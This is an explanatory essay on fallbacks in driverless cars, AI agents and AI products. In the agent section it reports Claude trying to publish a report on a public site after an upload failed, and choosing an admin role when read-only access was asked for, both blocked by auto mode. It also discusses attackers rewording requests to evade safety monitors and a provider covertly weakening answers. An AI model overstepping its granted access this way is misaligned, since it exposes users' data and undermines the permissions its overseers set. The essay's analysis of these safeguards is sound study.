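A United Nations forum adopted broader rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, from the security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that under these rules a car that relies on a person as its fallback must check that this person is ready before it hands over. If nobody is available or responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a newer name for the minimal risk condition. One version of the rules, draft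 Regulation No. 185, is not yet binding because the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object.

GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks the negotiations, lists a stricter proposal from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. When too little time remains for a handover, the car would have to bring itself to a safe condition instead. This is sensible because a driver who receives control one second before a crash can do little to prevent it, but may still be blamed for it.

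### Cruise: when moving was worse than staying still

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The programmed response to a side impact was to pull over, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

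Staying stopped was safer, but the fallback moved the car again so it could pull over. The software had not recognised that someone was under the car. Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane, and it might have been right after a real side impact.

Cruise then changed the software on 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash. This rule will sometimes leave a car blocking traffic unnecessarily, but that is much less serious than dragging someone. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

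### Waymo: more requests than staff could answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car sometimes first sends a confirmation request to Waymo's remote staff and waits at the junction for the answer. The staff give advice but do not drive the car.

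The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In a later filing to its regulator, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, Waymo staff or others had to move the car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

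San Francisco's emergency services and transport agency described the consequences in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026):

- The city recorded 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.
- A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay.
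- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

The city's staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping, so these counts are probably too low.

The two accounts differ about the early afternoon. Waymo said its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo had already suspended its service by then, which stops new trips but does not clear the cars already on the road.

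Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. Firefighters and dispatchers therefore lost their main way to get a car moved when they needed it most. The city had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency without getting an effective response.

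### A capacity calculation

A fleet can overload its remote staff. In an invented example, a company has 800 cars and 20 remote staff. On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes one minute to answer. That makes 800 minutes of work an hour, which keeps about 13 staff busy.

In a blackout, each car sends one request for every ten minutes it drives. Once the staff are fully occupied, the number of cars that can keep moving is:

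moving cars = staff × driving time between requests / time per request

This gives 20 × 10 / 1 = 200 moving cars. The other 600 stand still, and each car waits about half an hour for every ten minutes it drives. The company would need about 73 staff to answer every request immediately.

The 20 staff can no longer keep up once each car sends a request every 39 minutes of driving, which is far below the blackout rate and only about 50% more often than on a normal day. A small test would not reveal the problem, because 20 cars in a blackout would keep only two staff busy. This may be why Waymo found that its confirmation requests worked well in smaller outages.

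If the cars went back to one request an hour after the blackout, the staff would still need about 50 minutes to clear the backlog, unless the software cancelled requests that no longer mattered.

The example's staffing level of one person for every 40 cars is realistic. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). But outsiders cannot repeat the example's calculation for a real fleet, because they do not know how often the cars send requests. US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, and all of them refused to disclose this, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

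### What Waymo changed and what critics want

Waymo now receives an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic lights rise suddenly. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there no longer need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights, a Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company has given its hotline dispatchers more training and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

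Marking the region is the most important change because it reduces the number of requests. In the invented example, the 20 staff could almost keep up if cars sent a quarter as many requests. But the change also removes a check that Waymo had added as a precaution. Waymo's public accounts don't include the share of requests in which staff corrected the car's plan. The check added little safety if staff almost always agreed with the plan, but if they often corrected it, cars may now make those mistakes.

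Remote workers also make mistakes. The report from Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", not a software fault in the cars. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants the government to require backup remote staff. San Francisco's agencies asked for emergency plans that companies test with the city and update as their fleets grow.

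A harder criticism concerns where the cars waited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car that pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has reached a minimal risk condition. He wants the definition to include a minimum standard. The draft of the new UN rules had a similar gap. The engineering body SAE warned in *ADS* (2026) that the draft neither defined a stop in an unsafe place nor required manufacturers to report one.

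Smith also suspects that poor handling of the request queue made the delays worse. Some Waymo cars blocked others, so the order in which staff answered requests may have mattered. If ten cars are stuck behind one, none of the ten can move until staff answer the front car's request.

The trucking company Aurora (2026) describes a different design, in which the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if remote staff do not answer for any reason. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles do something similar if the connection fails or becomes too slow. Vehicles need the same fallback when staff are too overloaded to answer, even if the connection works. The design is harder to use in a city, where a taxi at a crowded junction may have nowhere to pull over.

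California's regulator has since allowed Waymo to expand. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan on 14 August, after asking how the company protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. Staff replied that the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for the cars' safety on public roads, and they made no finding on why the cars stopped in December.

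### When a software agent stops halfway

A stopped car may be in the way, but a software task that stops halfway can leave data split between two places or missing from both. Suppose an AI agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each old copy as it goes. If it stops after 4,000, staff who use either database will see only some of the customers. The safe states are before the task starts and after it finishes, so pressing a stop button partway through leaves the records in an unsafe state.

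Handing over is difficult too, because the person needs to know which steps the agent has completed. For example, when Claude Code goes back to manual approval after repeated blocks, the user may see a request for step 12 without knowing that step 11 failed. A good handover message would list what the agent has changed, what it has not done and what will happen if the user does nothing.

An agent can also do less, for example by switching to reading files without changing them, or by drafting an email without sending it. This is often the best fallback for an agent, as long as other people don't depend on the unfinished work.

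### Agents that improvise their own fallback

An agent works out its next step from the goal, so it may respond to a failure in a way nobody planned or tested, whereas a conventional program has only the fallbacks its programmers wrote.

Anthropic describes a case from inside the company in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and the upload failed. Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which would have delivered it but also made it available to anyone on the internet. Auto mode, the automatic check on Claude's actions, blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

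In another case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped that as well. Anthropic presents these cases as successes for its product but does not report how often Claude attempts such actions or how often auto mode misses them.

When an agent's first method fails, providers should let it try another, which is often useful, but not let it change who can see the data, where the data goes or what permissions it has. After a failed upload, the agent could try the same drive again and, if that fails, save the report on the user's computer and tell her. It would need her explicit approval to publish the report elsewhere. As with other permissions, software outside the model should enforce this rule.

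### Checkpoints and undo

A checkpoint is a saved state of the work that the user or the software can return to. The agent could copy all 10,000 customer records, check the copies, and only then delete the originals. If it failed after copying 4,000, it could discard the copies without losing any records.

Some tasks involve several organisations, so no single copy covers everything. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed pairing each step of a long task with another step that compensates for it. An agent that books a flight and a hotel but cannot hire a car would cancel the hotel, then the flight.

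Compensation does not always restore the original state. The airline may keep a fee, and an email can't be taken back once a stranger has read it. The agent should therefore leave irreversible steps until everything else has succeeded. In this example, it could check that a car is available before it pays for the flight.

Undo has other limits:

- If a colleague edits a shared file after the agent does, restoring the old version also erases the colleague's work.
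- An agent that can delete the checkpoints may do so by mistake, so they should be outside its reach.

Whether someone can undo a command may also depend on what they have saved. Programmers record versions of their code with a tool called Git, and one of its commands can discard every change made since the last recorded version. The command is harmless if nothing has changed since then, but it could otherwise destroy a day's work. Auto mode now checks for unsaved changes before deciding whether to allow it.

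Anthropic uses a similar idea to grade harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a temporary file on the user's own computer scores 0 because it is fully reversible. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

*Agentic AI needs an undo button*, an article in The Business Times, argues that companies should decide how much autonomy to give agents based on how well the agents' actions can be undone. This works well for edits and deletions, because a company can measure how reliably it reverses them. By the same reasoning, companies should be much stricter about messages, payments and publication, which an agent may be unable to take back.

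### What to test about a fallback

Engineers should test how often the fallback fails to start, how often it starts without good reason, and whether the software picks the right response. Cruise's car needed a test in which the software misread the kind of crash, because the car would have passed a test in which the software correctly classified a side impact.

The company should also test the fallback under peak load, with the whole fleet or every ward sending requests at once and only the staff who would be on duty at the worst hour. It should measure the longest waits as well as the average. It should keep raising the load until the fallback breaks, then set a limit below that load at which it will suspend the service.

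Testers should then look for anything that could disable the system and its fallback at the same time. The blackout that darkened the traffic lights also cut power at Waymo's facilities. Smith points out that if it had cut wireless communications as well, the cars could not have reached remote staff. In a hospital, a network fault could stop the X-ray tool and prevent its images from reaching the radiologist. Testers should switch off the network and check that someone on the ward knows which images nobody has read.

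Recovery from a failure needs its own test. Regulation 157 requires a person to restart the car, which works when a driver is inside but not when a taxi is empty. The taxi company has to decide who confirms that the taxi can safely move and in what order to restart a stranded fleet. An agent that resumes from a checkpoint may pay the same invoice twice, unless each payment has a unique reference that lets the bank reject the duplicate. Engineers can test for such errors by interrupting the agent after every step, restarting it and comparing the final result with that of an uninterrupted run.

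### What would settle the choice

Driverless taxi companies could already publish much of the evidence. For each request a car sends to remote staff, regulators need to know where the car waited, for how long, what it planned to do and whether staff changed that plan. If staff corrected 2 of 10,000 plans at unlit traffic lights, and neither mistake would have caused a serious crash, the company would have a good case for letting cars continue without staff approval. If staff corrected 200, the cars should keep requesting it, and the company should take them off the road before the queue of requests becomes too long.

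A company could then simulate a citywide blackout with three versions of its software. In the first, cars wait for an answer however long it takes. In the second, they look for a safe place to stop after 60 seconds without an answer, and in the third they proceed without confirmation. The company should compare the number of crashes, the minutes of delay to emergency vehicles and the number of stranded passengers. Regulators could require a new simulation each time the fleet doubles, along with a live exercise for the remote staff and the hotline.

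For software agents, independent researchers could make uploads fail, withdraw permissions and cut connections at random points in copies of real systems. They would compare agents free to improvise, agents limited to approved fallbacks, and agents that always restore the last checkpoint and stop. They would record how many tasks each group finished, how many harmful actions it attempted and how often it left the data damaged. Each group should face at least 300 failures, so that finding no leaks would rule out a leak rate much above 1%.

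If agents with approved fallbacks finished nearly as many tasks as agents that improvised, and did much less harm, providers should make approved fallbacks the default. If the agents with approved fallbacks finished far fewer, providers could allow improvisation where a checkpoint covers everything the agent can change and the agent cannot send data out. Researchers should also give people the half-finished tasks and ask them to complete or reverse each one. If most people cannot tell what the agent has already done, handing over is not a safe fallback for that task.

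## Should people be told that a fallback has happened?

A driver notices a fallback when it makes her car slow down and stop. But a programmer who sends a request to one AI model and gets an answer from another may not notice the switch unless someone tells her, because the window and the kind of text are the same.

Providers have two main reasons for not telling people about a fallback. A notice interrupts people, often over a change that doesn't affect their work. It can also help attackers, who can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. Without the notice, they have to judge from each answer whether the request triggered a safeguard.

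However, a user who knows that a weaker model answered can check the result more carefully. If the provider flagged her request by mistake, she can appeal, and the provider learns from her complaint. She can also plan around the restriction if it is likely to happen again. In 2026, two AI companies limited their models without telling the affected users, and both soon changed their approach.

### Codex: a switch that a user found in the logs

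In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. Automatic monitors looked for suspicious requests and sent risky ones to an older model, GPT-5.2, to keep attackers from using the new one. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentioned this routing, but the product at first showed users no notice when it happened.

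A week after the release, a subscriber noticed that the model had become slower and felt different. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, the subscriber described turning on the software's logs, which showed that GPT-5.2 had answered. In the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that false alarms about cybersecurity were locking people out.

OpenAI had good reason to expect false alarms. It had chosen to catch as many dangerous cases as possible, and had tested the monitor on difficult cases labelled by security experts. In that test, about 63% of the prompts and 76% of the model responses that the monitor flagged were not high-risk or harmful. These figures do not give the rate in ordinary use, where most requests are easier to classify but dangerous ones are also rarer.

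From the first day, users could verify their identity through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme to keep the newer model. But people who did not know about the switch had no reason to apply.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page then promised notices, first in a test version of the command-line program and within days in every version of Codex. OpenAI also planned to judge individual requests in most cases instead of restricting whole accounts. By April, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), users could see the switch in the product and had reported dozens of false alarms. The notice helped users report these errors but did not make the monitor more accurate. Repeated flags could still send all of an account's requests to the older model.

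### Fable 5: one safeguard in the open and another hidden

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. If a request about cybersecurity or biology triggered a safeguard, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic later adjusted the biology trigger. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, cites Anthropic's figure that these safeguards are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

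Fable 5 still answered requests about developing frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful. It could do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations or retraining a small part of the model. Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that, according to the 319-page system card, users would not see this happen.

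Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could be affected far more than the average customer. If they sent as many requests as the average customer, the safeguard would weaken about 30% of their answers (0.03 / 0.1). The share would be lower if they sent more.

Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break that rule. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic later explained why it had not told users. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner,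 with very few false alarms.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

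The strongest complaint about not telling users came from a Reddit user quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model*. The user would have accepted an open refusal, but not paying for answers that could damage their code. A programmer who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but she may build on a weakened answer for weeks without realizing it. Once the policy was public, AI researchers also had reason to doubt answers that Anthropic had not weakened.

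Anthropic reversed the decision the day after release. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users would see when flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. The restriction itself stayed, partly for national security reasons, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the safeguards, but by September it listed frontier model development among the categories with its lowest false alarm rates. It gives no figures, but the listing suggests that a visible safeguard can become fairly precise within a few months. Anthropic now charges for requests it refuses in those categories, to make large-scale probing more expensive. This discourages attackers without hiding the safeguard, though customers flagged by mistake also pay.

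### What users and programs now receive

In Claude's apps, a notice now explains that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains the reasons for a switch and what users can do:

- They can switch back from the model menu. The same check may act again unless they edit the earlier message.
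- They can turn automatic switching off, so that the conversation pauses and they choose what to do.
- They can report a mistaken block. Organisations with legitimate security or biology work can also apply for verified access, though not for every model.

The checks also cover files, search results and saved memory, so text that the user never wrote can cause a switch. A notice that said only "your request was flagged" could lead users to edit their request when the flagged text is somewhere else.

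By default, a program that calls Claude directly receives a refusal when its request is blocked, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and no other model takes over. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if the developer has turned on fallbacks, the program receives the name of the model that answered, a marker where one model took over from another, and a record of each attempt.

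Developers can still miss a switch. After one request falls back, Anthropic may send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those answers carry no marker, because no model refused the requests. A product that checks only for the marker would label only the first answer from the fallback model, so it should check the record of attempts. Refusals are also easy to overlook because they arrive as successful responses. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a monitor that counts only errors will not detect them.

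Anthropic sends this information to the developer, who decides whether the product's users see it.

### When the fallback is a person

Muse, Meta's personal assistant, can phone businesses for its users. In September 2026, Meta tested a version with half of its employees in which Muse could pass a call to a human contractor, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. Meta did this because some businesses hung up when they heard an AI. In some tests, human callers raised the success rate to between 95% and 98%. In its internal post, Meta described the success rate of AI calls only as lower.

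According to internal posts reported in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026), one tester learned only after a call that a person had made it. The tester had shared information assuming that only software would handle it. Meta told employees that it had trained the contractors making the calls to keep data safe, and one employee replied that training was not a security mechanism. A Meta vice-president conceded that starting without proper disclosure "was a miss", and the company withdrew the feature. A spokesman said that Meta would release it only with proper disclosures.

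Google's Duplex, an earlier system for booking tables and appointments by phone, also relied on people. In 2019, Google said that a human started about a quarter of the calls and that 15% of the calls the AI started needed human help, according to Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*. By those figures, people took part in about 36% of calls (25% + 0.15 × 75%). Perplexity, an AI search company, acknowledged "occasional" human support for its shopping agent but did not disclose how often people stepped in.

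When a provider switches between its own models, the user's data can stay within the company's software, but a human fallback shows the data to another person. A user may be willing to tell software why she needs a doctor's appointment but not want a call-centre worker to know, and a notice after the call cannot undo the disclosure. The provider should therefore ask her before handing the call to a worker, list what the worker will see, and let her make the call herself instead. The worker should get only the details needed for the booking, not the whole conversation.

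When an AI calls someone, the person who answers has an interest in disclosure too. Meta opened AI calling to paying subscribers in November. In a recreated call shared by a Meta employee, Muse said it was calling on his behalf and transcribing, but it did not explicitly say it was an AI (Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026)).

### Why silent fallbacks spoil tests

A tester who does not know about a fallback measures a mixture of two models and attributes the result to one. Suppose model A solves 80% of a set of programming tasks and model B solves 50%. The provider silently sends 30% of the tasks to B, and those tasks are no harder than the others:

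score the tester reports for A = 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

A's real score = 80%

The 71% is also a poor guide for other customers. A team whose work never triggers the safeguard would get 80%, while a security team that triggers it nine times in ten would get 53%.

If each answer had a label, the tester could report 560 out of 700 for A and 150 out of 300 for B. She still would not know how A performs on the kind of task the provider reroutes, which may be unusually difficult.

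Refusals cause a similar error. The *Fallbacks* page for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software warns that a refused task typically scores zero, which looks the same as a genuine failure. The software can report refusals as errors instead, and it records which model gave each answer. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a developer guide by Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), similarly warns that usage statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback model answers.

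Changes in results are hard to explain without such records. In the forum thread *GPT-5.2 doesn't work with the Response API*, a developer reported that a test that usually produced about 1 error in 300 runs suddenly produced 11. The same day, OpenAI's platform briefly displayed a message that it was using a default model instead. This report is unconfirmed, and the errors may have had another cause.

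Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have been harder to detect than the Codex switch, because the Codex logs listed GPT-5.2, while a weakened answer would correctly have been logged as Fable 5's. A researcher measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development, a question that matters for safety, might have reported a figure that was too low.

### What a notice should contain

A useful notice covers:

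- which model or person did the work, on every answer affected;
- the reason, including which file or message caused the switch;
- how much worse the fallback is at this kind of task, if anyone has measured it;
- how to switch back, continue without the fallback or report a mistake.

A fallback notice in an invented programming assistant could read: "Model B wrote this answer because our security check flagged login.py. In our tests, B fixed 50% of bugs like this one and A fixed 80%. Test the code before you use it." Buttons underneath would let the user switch back or report a mistake. The notice names the file but leaves out the exact words that triggered the check, because those would help an attacker more than an ordinary user.

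A small label on the answer is usually enough and interrupts less than a pop-up. Programs need the same facts in machine-readable form. The provider should test the notice with users, since even an accurate message can make decisions worse, as Jabbour and colleagues found with clinicians.

### When silence is defensible

A provider does not need to interrupt anyone when a second server takes over with the same model, or when nobody new sees the data and tests show that the fallback does equally well on the affected tasks. The provider should still log the switch, in case the tests missed a difference.

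In an emergency, the system can act first and explain later.

Security justifies keeping a fallback's exact trigger secret, and perhaps delaying the notice while the provider investigates a suspected attacker. A person should review any such delay and set an end date, because the suspect may be innocent. Security is a weaker reason for secretly giving worse answers, since the provider can openly refuse to give dangerous help.

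### What would settle the dispute

Nobody has published a direct comparison of how well attackers do when they are told about fallbacks and when they are not. OpenAI's tests before the Codex release suggest one measure, the hours needed to find a method that works. Its testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the monitor and found six methods that worked on all six test prompts, or about one per 230 hours. UK AISI needed only about 10 hours to develop a method that worked on most of its test prompts within 200 tries, so skill makes a large difference.

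Researchers could randomly divide equally skilled testers into three groups facing the same monitor. The monitor would openly switch models for one group, silently switch for another and refuse outright for the third. The researchers would then compare how many hours each group took to find a method that worked.

A second experiment would test how notices affect ordinary users. Programmers who had agreed to occasional switches to a weaker model would work on their own projects for several weeks, half with notices and half without. Researchers would count the weaker model's mistakes that reached the finished code, the time each group lost and the false alarms people reported.

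A provider could defend hiding a fallback from users for the most dangerous requests if doing so delayed skilled attackers by weeks and an open refusal did not. A delay of only a few hours would not justify leaving innocent users with worse answers that they cannot contest. If the provider did hide fallbacks, an outside auditor would have to check for false alarms, because the users affected would not know to complain.

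## When should new evidence change the interface and the oversight?

Notices and controls are based on tests of a particular version of a system under particular conditions. If the model, the users or the surroundings change, a warning can become false and a sensible precaution can do harm. For example, Waymo's confirmation requests worked in small outages but overwhelmed its remote staff in a large one.

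Supporters of frequent changes want providers to act quickly on new evidence. For example, OpenAI plans to remove its "Elevated Risk" labels once the risk has fallen far enough.

Supporters of stability reply that people learn a system by using it, and have to relearn it if it starts making different errors. Each change also weakens the evidence from earlier user tests. Anthropic has changed its browser extension's approval requirements at least twice since the pilot, so a study of the original prompts would be weak evidence of how people use the extension now.

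### What the monitoring signals can mean

Six signals from the running system can show that something needs to change. Each can also move for an innocent reason.

| Signal | Another possible explanation | Who should see it | What it should trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed errors | Staff are following up more patients and finding old mistakes | Operator and provider | A temporary restriction while engineers look for the cause |
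| Overrides: people reject the output | New staff, or a new warning that makes people more sceptical | Operator | An expert check of a sample of rejected results |
| Abstentions: the system declines to answer | Missing labels in the input files | Operator and provider | A check of the input, then of the confidence threshold |
| Escalations: the system passes cases to people | More cases overall | Operator and whoever plans staffing | More staff, or a limit on use before the queue grows |
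| False blocks: a safeguard stops something harmless | Users are reporting more of them, because the provider added a report button | The provider's safety team | A narrower safeguard, once tests show it still stops harmful requests |
| Shifts in input | A harmless change, such as a new file format | The provider's engineers | New tests on the new kind of input |

Users rarely need the signals themselves. They need to know when a signal has led to a change in what they should do.

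Feedback from users can mislead too. Rao and colleagues describe workshops where participants warned that users ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. If a hospital praised doctors for a low override rate, they could lower it by accepting results they doubted.

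A change in the inputs is often the earliest sign of trouble, because software can measure it the same day. The hypothetical scan tool in the worked example misses about 10 cases per 10,000 scans, nearly all of them on portable scans. If the share of portable scans rose from 20% to 40%, the tool would miss more than 18, even though the tool had not changed. If the hospital refers portable scans to radiologists, reading them would take 133 hours instead of 67. The hospital should plan for that extra time before anyone retrains the model.

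### Setting an alarm for the scan tool

Confirmed errors are the most direct signal, but their number varies by chance. Suppose a hospital has not yet started to refer portable scans to radiologists. The company expects the tool to miss 10 cases per 10,000 scans there and wants to know if the miss rate has doubled, which would mean 20. If misses happen independently, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution:

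chance of exactly k misses = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here m is the expected number of misses. The chance of an alarm is the sum of these chances for every count at or above the threshold.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarm when the rate is normal | Alarm when the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 14 misses | 14% | 93% |
| 16 misses | 5% | 84% |
| 18 misses | 1% | 70% |

Sixteen is a reasonable compromise, but an alarm would still be weak evidence that the miss rate had doubled. If the rate doubled in 1 period out of 20, only about half of the alarms would be real. The first response should therefore be quick and easy to reverse, such as having radiologists read more scans while engineers investigate.

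The calculation assumes that the hospital eventually learns about every miss. No radiologist there reads a scan in full when the tool reports no finding, so the hospital learns of a miss only if the patient is diagnosed later. If half of the patients whose disease the tool missed go to another hospital or are never diagnosed, the hospital would count about 5 misses in a normal period and 10 after the miss rate doubled. An alarm at 16 would then detect the doubling only 5% of the time. An alarm at 9 would detect it 67% of the time, with false alarms in 7% of normal periods, but the hospital would choose that threshold only if it knew it was counting only half the misses.

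Rereading 1,000 random unflagged scans would take a radiologist about 33 hours, and they would contain only about one miss, or two if misses had doubled, which is too few to reliably show the change. The hospital therefore has to follow up its patients. If patients with missed findings usually return within six months, it cannot finish counting January's misses until July. Referring every portable scan to radiologists would speed this up, because they would find about 8 of the 10 misses immediately. The hospital would still find misses on other scans only later.

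The company can get an answer sooner by combining results from ten hospitals of the same size. It would expect 100 misses per 100,000 scans, or 200 if the miss rate doubled at all of them, and chance would almost never produce that difference. But if the rate doubled at only one hospital, the total would rise from 100 to 110, which is within normal variation. The company therefore also needs a separate count for each hospital.

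### Why a more accurate update can make results worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust a system's predictions about elderly patients. The developer replaces the system with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the predictions about those patients.

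They tested the idea with paid online workers in a game. An AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective, and was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, but then earned nothing for that object. Always accepting Marvin's answers would earn nothing on average, so to make money players had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

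Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players received an update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. In one version of the update, Marvin made no new errors. For example, it might now be wrong only on small blue squares. Players with this version did better than before. In another version, Marvin made errors on objects it had previously judged correctly, and players did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate Marvin.

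The pay rates help explain this. Suppose a player knows exactly which 20 of every 100 objects Marvin gets wrong. She accepts its answers on the other 80 and earns $3.20. After an update, Marvin is wrong on only 15. In the worst case, all 15 are among the 80 she trusts, and if she keeps her old rule, she earns $2.60 on 65 right answers, loses $2.40 on 15 wrong ones, and ends up with 20 cents. If all 15 are among the 20 she already avoids, she still earns $3.20 and can gradually learn to accept the other five.

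Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

They also trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The second model in each pair learned from 5,000 examples instead of 200 and performed better overall, but the compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Developers can raise the score by training the new model with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right. At first this reduces accuracy only a little, but reaching a very high score can reduce it a lot.

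The game gave players feedback after every decision, which doctors rarely get, so doctors might take longer to notice that the AI was making errors in different cases. But doctors may spot some new errors from the scan itself, using expertise the players didn't have.

There has been little later work on the problem. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the extra penalty to each user and found that this could improve the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy. In one test, the improvement ranged from about 4% to about 60% across six user groups, using the best method for each. However, a hospital that gave each doctor a different version would have to validate and monitor every version.

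A simpler step is to list the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If many of them share a feature that doctors can recognise, such as the patient's age, the company should tell doctors about it or delay the update.

### Rules for monitoring and updates

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Under the amended text (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider needs a written monitoring plan. Makers of products that already have one under certain EU product laws can add the AI elements to that plan.

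Article 72 does not list the signals to measure or set a threshold for action. The European Union originally wanted a binding template for the monitoring plan, but now requires the Commission to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom to fit the plan to their product, but it also lets them choose signals that are unlikely to reveal a problem.

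The start date of the performance monitoring duty is unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the duty began to apply to AI in products such as medical devices. But providers of this AI would have to check it against requirements that do not apply until August 2028, so the duty may have little effect before then.

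After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate and take corrective action, but the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Systems already on the market also have a grace period that ends if their design changes significantly, so a company could have a legal reason not to fix a known weakness.

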